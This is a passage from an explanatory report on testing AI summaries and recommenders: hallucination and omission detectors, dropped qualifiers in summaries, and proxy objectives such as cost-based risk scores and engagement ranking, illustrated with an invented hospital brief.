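| Detector for Epic IP Insights (Yesil Science) | 295 units from five summaries | 97% |
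| GPT-5 mini in several steps (Hirsch and colleagues) | 50 sentences, six possible labels | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini (Atasoy and colleagues) | 235 news summaries | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Atasoy and colleagues) | 235 news summaries | 88% |

The tasks in the table differ too much for its results to be a ranking. Choosing among six labels is harder than choosing between two, and judging a whole summary is harder than judging one fact. Agreement, like accuracy, looks better when errors are rare, as in the hospital summaries. Still, the table suggests that LLM judges do considerably better than the small entailment model that Faujdar and Kadvani ran on a laptop. The judges in the table are from 2025, and stronger models have come out since.

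The human labels used to evaluate detectors are themselves uncertain. Atasoy and colleagues had GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for hallucinations in two older sets of news summaries. When both models disagreed with the original human label, two people re-examined the case. They sided with the models 71% of the time on one set and 87% on the other. With the revised labels on the 235 summaries, GPT-5 mini's accuracy rose from 86% to 90% and Gemini's from 88% to 96%, widening the gap between them from two points to six.

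These gains may be overstated. The two people had helped write the paper, and they saw the models' explanations before they decided, which could have persuaded them. They also rechecked only disputed cases, so any wrong label that matched both models was never corrected. A hospital that builds its own test set should have two people label the claims before either sees a model's output, then use the model to find labels to recheck.

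The best-known public leaderboard for hallucination in summaries comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from a customer's documents. Vectara also develops the detector that scores the leaderboard, so it has a commercial interest in showing that hallucination is a serious problem and that its detector measures it well. The results may still be right, but they are worth confirming with other sources.

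A model's rate on such a leaderboard can change even if the model doesn't. Vectara's original test used fairly short documents. Its newer dataset has longer, more specialised ones, including legal and medical texts, on which models tend to make more errors. A higher rate on the new test than on the old one therefore doesn't show that a model got worse. Replacing the detector can also change every model's score.

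Vectara's researchers also worked on two related benchmarks. FaithBench, from 2024, contains human-labelled summaries chosen because popular detectors disagreed on them. The best detectors of the time were right only about half the time, but they would do better on a random sample, which would include fewer hard cases. FaithJudge, from 2025, gives an LLM judge examples of errors that people have marked in other summaries of the same document. This can make the judge more reliable, but people must first label summaries of every document in the test. A hospital with new incident reports each quarter could not easily do that.

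Hallucination rates can also depend more on the dataset than on how strictly people label it. Atasoy and colleagues used two datasets with original hallucination rates of 18% and 52%. The 18% set had the stricter rule, since a doubt from any one of three experts was enough to fail a summary, while the 52% set required a majority. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the summaries themselves.

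These benchmarks don't measure how well a detector works on the hospital's own briefs, but the hospital can measure this with seeded errors. A nurse takes old briefs that people have already checked and adds 40 fabricated claims, half of them obvious, such as an incident on a ward that does not exist, and half as plausible as the pharmacist shortage. If the detector flags all 20 obvious claims and 9 of the 20 plausible ones, its overall recall is 29 of 40, or 73%, but its recall on the claims most likely to fool the director is only 45%. The nurse should also count how many correct claims the detector flags, because false alarms could easily outnumber the few real fabrications in a normal brief.

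## Finding omitted information

To find an omission such as the broken call bells on Ward 4, a tester has to start from the incident reports and check what reached the brief. But a two-page brief on 400 reports must leave out nearly everything, so a missing detail is an error only if a particular reader needed it for a decision. The director of nursing needs to know that broken bells may explain the falls on Ward 4. The engineer who repairs the bells needs dates and room numbers, which would clutter the director's brief. As before, the hospital and its numbers are invented.

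Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, collected comments from ten physicians on a tool that summarises patient records. The researchers suspect that the tool left out useful information partly because it used the same prompt for emergency and primary care physicians, who look for different things in a record. The physicians also complained 17 times about irrelevant information, so including everything that might matter isn't a solution. For example, one summary for a colonoscopy patient listed her bunions and chicken pox.

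### Salience and coverage

Finding an omission takes two judgements. Salience is how much a piece of source information belongs in the summary for a given reader, and coverage is whether, or how fully, the summary includes it. An omission is information that is salient but not covered:

| Information in the Ward 4 reports | Salient for the director? | Covered in the brief? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
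| Nine patients fell | Yes | Yes | Correct |
| Seven fell while the call bells were out of order | Yes | No | Omission |
| One patient was wearing blue slippers | No | No | Correct |
| The reports arrived on nine different days | No | Yes | Clutter |

Anyone who can read the brief and the reports can judge coverage, but judging salience requires knowledge of the decision. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), two language models graded how serious it would be to omit each of 171 details from a medical note. They agreed only slightly more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.18 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With a written rubric, a different pair of models reached 0.66 on a larger set. The hospital should therefore write down what makes a fact important before anyone grades it. For example, a fact could count as critical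 if omitting it might change which ward gets a nurse.

A summary may cover a point only partially. If the brief mentions "equipment problems" on Ward 4, it refers indirectly to the bells but doesn't tell the director that most of the falls happened while the bells were broken.

### How often summaries omit information

The physicians in the study by Kahl and colleagues commented on 147 summaries. They reported missing information 46 times and fabricated or wrong information five times. One summary did not mention that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, although one of the notes it summarised did.

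These are counts of comments, not error rates. Physicians can report only the omissions they notice, so the true number could well be higher. The tool ran on the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and could handle only 8,192 tokens of input and output combined. Another 27 comments concerned technical limits like this one. If a note didn't fit and never reached the model, the hospital would log the loss as poor input.

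*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) reports error rates in summaries of 100 emergency visits in San Francisco. Of GPT-4's summaries, 47% omitted clinically relevant information, 42% contained fabrications and 10% contained inaccuracies. Only 33% were free of all three, compared with 10% of the older GPT-3.5-turbo's. Most omissions concerned the physical examination or the history of the patient's complaint. The potential for harm was low on average, at 0.57 on a scale up to 7, but three errors scored 4 or more, which meant possible permanent harm.

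Omissions and fabrications were almost equally common in San Francisco, whereas the physicians in the other study reported nine times as many omissions as fabrications. Part of the difference comes from redacted passages in the San Francisco records. Williams and colleagues list 15 cases in which the model filled one in, for example with "headache". A hospital that gives its model complete records would not see this error.

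Newer models fabricate less but still leave things out, so a low fabrication rate is no evidence that a system omits little. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not fabricate or distort anything in 75 answers about research papers on microbes and cancer. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most omissions of the four models, judged against experts' answers.

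### Dropped qualifiers

A summary can also omit the words that limit a finding. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes that broaden a conclusion: dropping the group or number it applied to, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

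One trial found that a weekly 0.75 or 1.5 mg dose of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the doses, the placebo comparison and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind. The table shows how many more of the 100 summaries contained one:

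| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that forbids inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 69 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 4 |

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies made most of them worse, and nobody has established why. Lowering the temperature to zero cut the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%. Summaries that human experts wrote for a medical journal's digest were not significantly broader than the original articles, and the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high for the models as for the experts.

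The measure is strict because it relies largely on grammar. In a finding that linked bariatric surgery to fewer cancers, changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counted as an overgeneralisation, though few physicians would act differently because of it. Utrecht University's press release *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* calls the chatbots' conclusions inaccurate, but Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether they were broader than the original, not whether they were false.

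All of these models date from early 2025 or before, and a test of newer ones found the opposite error, though in a different task. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise paragraphs from computer science papers to withstand peer review. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the original claims and retracted another 8%, compared with 15% and 0.2% for GPT-4o. In paragraphs that analysed results, GPT-6 Astra also added 1.3 unsupported qualifications per 100 words, compared with 0.04 in the originals, while Claude Opus 5.5 added almost none.

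The wording of the request made a large difference here too. When Liao and colleagues asked the models only to polish the text, none of them added such qualifications. When they asked GPT-6 Astra for a scientifically accurate paragraph, it added about 80% as many as it did with the peer review prompt. So asking for accuracy made several older models overstate findings in summaries and a newer one understate them in revisions. A hospital can't predict from these results which error its own model will make, so it should test for both.

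*From Tokens to Semantics* describes how to build such a test. The tester writes a text in which every claim has a narrow scope, such as one region, one period or one group of clients, and checks whether the summary keeps those limits. The hospital could add a report stating that falls among patients over 80 on Ward 3's night shift doubled in February. If the brief states that falls on Ward 3 doubled, it has dropped the age group, the shift and the month. The tester also uses a plain text without narrow claims as a control, to check whether the model fails only on the difficult text.

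### Why LLM judges miss omissions

An LLM judge can search for omissions if given the reports and the brief, but language models have been much worse at noticing missing text than added text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava et al., 2025) gave 14 models a poem, a sequence of numbers or a set of code changes, along with a copy that lacked about a tenth of the lines or numbers, and asked them to list what was missing. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71%, where F1 combines precision and recall. When the task was instead to find foreign lines inserted into the poems, each of the three models tested scored nearly 99.5%.

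Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the tokens it has received when it produces the next one. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, leaves no tokens to weigh. Marking every gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, which supports this explanation. Placeholders aren't a practical remedy, because a tester would need to know where the gaps were to mark them.

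These models are from mid-2025 or earlier. Simple software can compare two copies of a poem without a language model, but a summary rewords its source, which makes the comparison harder. Fox and colleagues tested this case with medical notes written from consultations. In 293 pairs, one note lacked a fact that the other contained, and in another 202, one note had an added or altered fact. Eight judge designs, all based on the same GPT model, assessed the notes against the transcript. They rated the note with the added or altered fact below the correct one in 79–94% of pairs, counting ties as half. They rated the note with the omission lower in only 50–63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

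In real use, there is no complete version of the same note to compare with. When judging single notes, the best design that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones. A design that gave yes-or-no verdicts flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones. A Gemini model showed the same gap between omissions and other errors, although one design based on it did better on single notes, catching about 20% of omissions with a false alarm rate below 4%.

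Better instructions helped a little. One judge was instructed not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction did not improve detection, but adding one to report omissions raised the detection rate from 13% to 26%, while false alarms stayed at 12%. A hospital that buys a judge should check whether the judge's prompt mentions omissions.

### Listing the facts first

Changing the task helped more than changing the wording. "Is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to look for, whereas "Does the note record the allergy to clindamycin?" does. Fox and colleagues built a detector that works in four steps:

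1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. It removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity.
3. A judge decides for each fact whether the note contains it.
4. The detector flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The four-step detector caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission, with 2.7% false alarms. A single prompt that told the model to follow much the same procedure, with enough room to reason, caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. For omissions graded critical, the detector caught 40% and the single prompt caught 59%. The single prompt cost about 5 cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the detector, but it returned only a score, while the detector named the missing fact.

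When asked for one overall score, an ordinary judge ranked 57% of the omission pairs correctly without the list and 63% with it. Asking for a separate verdict on each listed fact raised this to 79%. Averaging those verdicts loses much of the gain, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. Complete notes covered 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%. In one test, flagging any note that missed a critical fact caught 20.6% of omissions, while a cut-off on the average caught 7.6% with the same false-positive rate.

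The four-step detector caught none of the 57 omissions in which the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, and the single prompt caught four. Whether such an omission is an error depends on how people read the document. If the document mentions the bells only in a maintenance appendix, a director who reads just the ward sections will miss them.

Thresholds set on artificial errors did not carry over to real notes either. On 261 notes from commercial products, the false alarm rate rose to 22% for the four-step detector and 44% for the single prompt, partly because real notes leave out more facts. With a new threshold, the single prompt caught 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission at a 5% false alarm rate. The hospital would have to set its own threshold using briefs that people have checked.

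Fox and colleagues work for Composo, a company that evaluates AI systems, so they have a commercial interest in the problem, but their company's judge was among those that did badly. Their results also show that searching for omissions can't replace checking claims. When they ranked notes by how many listed facts each contained, the note with added or altered content ranked below its counterpart in only 66% of pairs, because an invented statement doesn't lower that count.

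### Checklists and questions

The hospital can apply the same idea by hand. A nurse who has not seen the brief reads the reports and lists what the director needs to know. If the nurse read the brief first, its choice of topics would seem natural, and a well-organised page on staffing might keep the nurse from thinking about equipment. The list should include fixed items such as deaths, serious injuries and equipment faults, as well as whatever stands out that quarter. The nurse weights each fact using the written rubric, and a second person then looks for each fact in the brief.

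The result can be expressed as a coverage score:

coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the weight of fact i, and cᵢ is 1 if the brief covers it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the list has ten facts, three with a weight of 3 and seven with a weight of 1, for a total weight of 16. The scores depend on which two facts the brief omits:

| The brief omits | Unweighted coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|
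| Two facts of weight 3 | 8/10 = 80% | 10/16 = 62.5% |
| Two facts of weight 1 | 8/10 = 80% | 14/16 = 87.5% |

The unweighted score doesn't distinguish a brief that omits the broken bells from one that omits something minor. The weighted score does, but its weights are somewhat arbitrary. If the heavy facts had a weight of 5, omitting two of them would give 12/22, or about 55%. The score is useful for comparing quarters or versions of the assistant, as long as the weights stay the same. A safer rule for deciding whether a particular brief can go to the director is to send it back if any fact of weight 3 is missing.

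Another method is to turn each item into a question and have a language model answer it from the brief alone. For example, the answer to "What was out of order during most of the Ward 4 falls?" is "the call bells", according to the reports. If the brief mentions only "equipment problems", the model should reply that it doesn't know, whereas a lenient judge might accept that phrase as full coverage. The question must not contain its own answer, as "Were the call bells broken?" does. The tester should also ask the model each question without the brief and discard any it still gets right, since a correct answer to those doesn't show that the brief contains the fact.

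A language model used to write the list or the questions may overlook the same things as the model that wrote the brief. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, models from Google and OpenAI tended to omit the same information. A person who knows the wards should therefore add to any list a model generates.

### Learning salience from past summaries

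Clinicians have written summaries for decades, and these show what they thought worth including. In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) used such summaries to train a detector of omissions in summaries of hospital stays. They define a sentence's salience as the probability that a clinician would include its content in the summary, given the rest of the record.

To build OmitEHR's training data, GPT-5-mini compared 2.9 million sentences from 5,000 hospital stays with the clinicians' summaries. It labelled each sentence as absent from the summary, indirectly reflected in it or directly stated. A small model then learned to predict from a sentence and its context whether a clinician would include the content. For a new patient, OmitEHR ranks all the sentences by salience, has an LLM judge check the top 100 against the AI-written summary, and lists those that the summary doesn't cover.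 This takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 cents per summary.

Two clinicians reviewed the results for 25 hospital stays that Gemini 2.5 Pro had summarised. They saw the ten highest-ranked candidates from OmitEHR and ten from a similar system in which GPT-5-mini judged importance directly, without knowing which system had produced which:

| Mean confirmed omissions per summary | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini judging importance |
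|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR did clearly better by either standard, but the clinicians often disagreed. Of its 250 candidates, at least one clinician confirmed 141 and both confirmed 71. The clinicians also saw a short AI-written explanation of each candidate's background, which may have influenced them. The review measured precision but not recall, because nobody read the full records, of about 580 sentences each, to find what OmitEHR had missed. In a separate test, its top 100 contained on average 52% of the sentences that GPT-5-mini had labelled as salient, so the rest would not have reached the coverage check.

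A more basic problem is that the detector learns past clinicians' habits, including their omissions. If they rarely mentioned a patient's difficulty paying for medicine, OmitEHR will learn that such sentences have low salience and fail to flag their omission, so the summary will look complete. The same could happen with conditions that clinicians tend to neglect. One physician in the study by Kahl and colleagues noticed that a summary had left out a severe premenstrual disorder, despite changes to the patient's medication for it, and wondered whether the model was biased against mentioning women's symptoms. A detector trained on summaries with that bias would miss the same omissions.

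There is good evidence that clinicians' notes have gaps. Fox and colleagues used language models to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with the transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 and 7.1 per note in the two collections. In the first collection, 56% of discrepancies were missing facts. This standard was stricter than the one clinicians apply, since a good note can leave out some of what a patient says. But in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated summaries without such a strict standard and still found a significant omission in a colleague's summary. They rated the AI-written summary higher in 25 of 70 cases.

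A hospital that uses such a detector can partly compensate for omissions in past clinicians' summaries by adding items that must always appear. It can also have someone read a random sample of the sentences the detector ranks low. Cases in which missing information later caused harm are especially useful, because they show what past summaries should have included. This kind of training isn't practical for the quarterly brief, because Lin and colleagues trained on 3,500 hospital stays and the hospital produces only four briefs a year.

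### Setting thresholds for importance and coverage

A detector that scores both importance and coverage needs a threshold for each. Thresholds that are too strict hide omissions, while loose ones make the reviewer reread most of the source. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing thresholds that keep the share of missed omissions below a limit.

An LLM judge rates each source sentence from 0 to 1 for importance and for absence from the summary. CARE shows the sentence to the reviewer if importance is at least τ and absence is at least γ. With τ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, it would show a sentence about the call bells that scored 0.8 for importance and 1.0 for absence. The loss for a document is the share of its true omissions that CARE fails to show, so if it shows eight of ten, the loss is 0.2.

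To choose τ and γ, the researchers start with documents in which the true omissions are labelled. They fix an order for the possible pairs of thresholds, from loosest to strictest, and test in turn whether each pair keeps the average loss below the limit, here 15%. They stop at the first pair that fails the statistical test. From the pairs that passed, they choose the one that shows the reviewer the fewest sentences. If new documents resemble the labelled ones, the average loss will stay below 15% with 95% confidence. This takes at least 19 labelled documents, because even if none had any loss, the p-value would be 0.85ⁿ, which first drops below 0.05 at n = 19.

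The two thresholds have to be set together. When Bedi and colleagues set the importance threshold first and then added an absence threshold, the second removed true omissions that the first had kept. The average loss rose to between 19% and 50%, depending on document type.

With the thresholds set together, CARE found 89–92% of the labelled omissions in five collections of documents. The reviewer's workload varied much more. CARE showed reviewers 26% of the source sentences for short radiology reports and 29% for doctor–patient conversations, but 62–72% for long hospital records and research articles. A reviewer who must read two-thirds of the source saves little time by using the summary.

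The labels are partly responsible. GPT-5 produced them, using a human-written summary as a guide, and labelled 44–61% of all source sentences in the three collections of long documents as important but missing. Many of these "omissions" were probably details that a good summary leaves out, because a summary a tenth as long as its source could hardly include that much, even allowing for repetition in the source. Clinicians also disagreed about what counts as an important omission. On the conversations, the loss was 7% by one clinician's labels, but 21% by another's, which exceeded the limit. Because the limit applies to the average, 56–94% of the long documents still had at least one omission that CARE did not show.

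In a small trial, three clinicians did 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE. With CARE, the share of labelled omissions flagged by either the clinician or the tool rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, and the time per review did not change. But the higher figure counts every labelled omission that CARE displayed, whether or not the clinician agreed or corrected the summary. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose only from 50.4% to 60.3%, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

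### Changing one fact in the source

Another approach tests coverage by altering the source instead of searching the summary. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, replace one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measure how much less likely the same summary becomes. If the summary mentions the fact, it should fit the altered source less well. If the summary leaves the fact out, the change should make little difference. The measure is

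Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

where S is the summary, X the original source, X′ the altered one, and ℓ the average log-probability that a language model gives to each token of the summary. Suppose the tester changes "call bells" to "ceiling lights" in the Ward 4 reports. For a brief that mentions the bells, ℓ might fall from −1.2 to −1.5, giving a Δ of 0.3. For one that doesn't, it might fall from −1.10 to −1.11, giving a Δ of 0.01. A small Δ therefore suggests an omission.

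The researchers tested this on 80 pairs of meeting summaries. One summary in each pair included a chosen fact and the other left it out. With one replacement per fact, four small open-weight models had AUROCs of 0.71–0.78. Averaging over up to three replacements raised this to 0.76–0.83. When the researchers used replacements for other facts instead, the AUROC fell to about 0.54, so the signal depends on changing the right fact.

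It also depends on wording. Rephrasing a fact without changing its meaning can make a summary less likely too, because fewer words match. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted this effect from the single-replacement scores, the AUROC was only 0.59–0.62 on the 76 pairs with usable paraphrases. Much of the original result may therefore reflect shared words rather than shared meaning, and a fact that a summary covers in different words could look omitted.

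The method needs token probabilities, which some commercial models don't provide, and somebody still has to choose the facts to test. Once the hospital has a checklist, it is simpler to ask a strong LLM judge whether the brief contains each item. Karkehabadi and colleagues did not compare their method with such a judge. The best alternative they tried was a small entailment model, which had an AUROC of 0.64.

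## Checking whether a system optimises the wrong measure

A system can read and describe complete data correctly and still recommend the wrong action, because it optimises something other than what its designers wanted. To detect this, the tester has to measure the intended outcome separately, since neither comparing the output with the source nor measuring how well the system predicts its own target will reveal the problem. This applies to recommenders, which choose what to show people, and to predictive scores, which estimate a risk or a need. Language models can also have preferences that nobody chose as a target, but these need different tests.

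### How a proxy objective arises

A model can learn only from recorded data. Hospital databases don't record which patients would have been safer with one more nurse, so the designers choose a quantity that is recorded, such as the number of incident reports. Training then adjusts the model to predict that quantity as closely as possible, even where it differs from the real goal.

A recommender usually predicts several actions and adds them up:

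score = Σ wₖpₖ

Here pₖ is the probability that this user takes action k, and wₖ is the weight the designers give that action. Suppose a click has a weight of 1 and a share a weight of 5. An article with a 30% chance of a click and a 2% chance of a share scores 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40. One with a 20% chance of a click and a 6% chance of a share scores 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50, so it ranks higher. Readers' satisfaction with either article affects the ranking only through their clicks and shares.

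Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a summary of a workshop with staff from seven large platforms, that the full formula often has hundreds of extra terms. They also point out that a platform has objectives at four levels: the weights in the formula, the one- or two-week tests that decide whether a change launches, team goals over six to 12 months, and company goals such as the number of daily users. A tester should ask what the system optimises at each level.

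The hospital's assistant, whose ranking aims to reduce the number of reports, estimates how many an extra nurse would prevent on each ward (the numbers are again invented):

| | Ward 1 | Ward 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports last quarter | 90, all trivial | 8, all serious injuries |
| Reports that an extra nurse would prevent | 18 | 2 |
| Serious injuries that an extra nurse would prevent | 0 | 2 |

The assistant recommends Ward 1, even if every estimate in the table is right.

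The recommendation then helps change the next round of data, whereas ordinary data drift comes from changes outside the system. Ward 1 gets the nurse, and its manager, who knows that the hospital wants fewer reports, tells staff to stop filing near misses. Reports fall from 90 to 60. When the developers retrain the model on these data, the nurse appears to have prevented 30 incidents, so the model ranks wards like Ward 1 even higher.

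Such feedback loops can arise without anyone gaming the numbers. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes how an algorithm trained on people's behaviour determines what they see, which affects how they behave next. One example is MusicLab, an experiment in which people rated songs by unknown artists, listed in order of earlier downloads. Songs that got ahead early were easier to find and so gained more downloads. A song's popularity varied widely between identical runs, and its quality, measured in a control group, was a poor predictor of its success. Training a model on those downloads as a measure of taste would therefore have taught it to favour songs that had been lucky early on.

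### A risk score that predicted costs

A well-documented case of a proxy objective comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are limited, so an algorithm scores the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

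The algorithm predicted a patient's total medical costs over the next year. This target was reasonable because sicker patients usually cost more and the programme was partly meant to save money. Most of the industry used the same target. The algorithm also predicted costs well for both groups. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

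The researchers then compared the health of patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia at the same score. If two groups cost the same but one is sicker, the sicker group must be receiving less care for a given level of illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients did cost less, by $1,801 a year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, lower trust in the health system and doctors treating Black patients differently. The algorithm did not use race as an input, so removing race could not have fixed the disparity.

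To find out how much the target mattered, they trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest:

| Training target | Black patients in the group | Group's share of all costs | Group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
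| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

An accuracy test would show only modest differences between these models, but the share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first to the last. A simulation based on the original scores replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the Black share from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health, which a real algorithm has to predict, so 46.5% is not a forecast of what a new target would achieve.

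The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with costs cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The study did not test whether patients became healthier as a result.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition counts only once a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who rarely see a doctor appear healthier than they are. This probably made the measured gap too small. A more serious objection is that the sickest patients aren't necessarily the ones who would benefit most from extra help. The health system assumed they were, and the new targets were based on the same assumption.

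A later study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025), compared the same three targets using a method called AEquity. It reports that a sample of 1,024 patients, 3% of the available data, was enough to identify the least biased target. With this method, a person still has to think of the alternative targets.

### Whether clicks measure what people want

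In recommenders, the proxy is engagement, which includes clicks, shares and viewing time. Lerman argues that a system trained on behaviour will favour whatever provokes quick emotional reactions, because these are easier to predict than considered judgements. If so, better prediction could make the recommendations worse for the user.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each of 806 users and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets, in mixed order, by whether they wanted to see more like them.

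The engagement-based ranking favoured angry tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations) and tweets hostile to the user's political opponents (by 0.24). Users preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to those the ranking selected, by 0.18 standard deviations, but across all tweets they slightly preferred the ranking's selection, by 0.06. Engagement was therefore a bad measure of what users wanted from political content, although it was tolerable overall.

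Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. Participants blamed the ranking algorithms, which they believed put engagement ahead of quality. The researchers chose people who showed this mismatch and excluded four who didn't, so the study can't establish how common it is.

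Defenders of engagement can reply that clicks carry real information. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed, and over three months those users' time fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The normal rankings also used signals other than engagement, so the drop can't all be due to removing engagement signals. Spending more time on a platform doesn't prove that users benefit, but people do seem to find something in the ranked feed that they miss in the chronological one.

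*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment in which personalised rankings produced much more consumer surplus than a uniform list of bestsellers, although some users gained far more than others. Consumer surplus is the value people get from a purchase beyond what they pay. Economists usually estimate it from people's choices, so the result may partly depend on the assumption that choices reveal what is good for people.

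Stated preferences have their own problem, because asking people what they want doesn't remove their biases. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's 20 or so tweets by the user's stated preferences, the top ten became less angry and less partisan, mainly because tweets from the user's political opponents disappeared, along with hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from opponents.

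Surveys are also sparse. Platforms can question only a small fraction of users, so they train models to predict how everyone else would answer. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, which means they accounted for only about 4% (0.2²) of the variation. A ranking based on them would optimise a weak estimate of a stated preference, which is itself a proxy.

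### A news app with three measures

Neither behaviour nor surveys can be taken as the truth, so an audit should keep them separate. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) did this for a mobile news app, using 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended articles and 17,512 clicks from January to June 2026. The profiles listed the topics users said they were interested in, the recommendation logs recorded what the system selected for them, and the clicks showed what they opened.

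For 77% of the 698 users with enough data, the category they clicked most was among their stated interests. Pairing users with somebody else's stated interests still gave 62%, because many people choose the same popular categories. Park also measured the overlap between each user's stated categories and their three most-clicked ones, dividing the number of categories in both sets by the number in either. If a user chose politics, sport and technology but mostly clicked politics, health and business, the overlap is 1/5, or 0.2. The average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for the mismatched pairs. Stated interests gave some information about what users clicked, but left most of the pattern unexplained.

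The link between recommendations and clicks was weaker still. Of the 11,440 clicks on days with a recorded recommendation list, 11.3% were on articles in that user's list. If the lists had been drawn at random from all the articles recommended that day, the figure would have been about 9.1%. Most clicks came through other parts of the app, including 65% through headline sections. A publisher that treated every click as a response to its recommender would mostly be measuring reading that happened elsewhere in the app.

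The app's news also looks more varied when measured by recommendations than by clicks. The largest category made up 37% of recommended articles but 69% of clicks. Part of this gap is an artefact, because someone who clicks five times can't cover as many categories as a list of 100 articles. When Park compared equal numbers of recommendations and clicks for each user, much of the gap disappeared. Among users with enough data, the chance that two randomly drawn articles came from the same category was still 8 percentage points higher for clicked articles than for recommended ones.

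The logs don't record whether users saw the recommended articles, whether the list appeared before the click, or whether anyone read past the first line. The app kept only the current version of each profile, so some of the stated interests may have been changed after the click. The audit included no survey of user satisfaction. Its results are not a score for the recommender's quality, and Park does not present them as one.

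### A sleep reminder that increased late-night use

An attempt to correct a system's effects can also increase the proxy measure that the system optimises. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses an experiment that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips urging viewers to go to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the clips' ranking scores between 1 am and 5 am until the user had received one.

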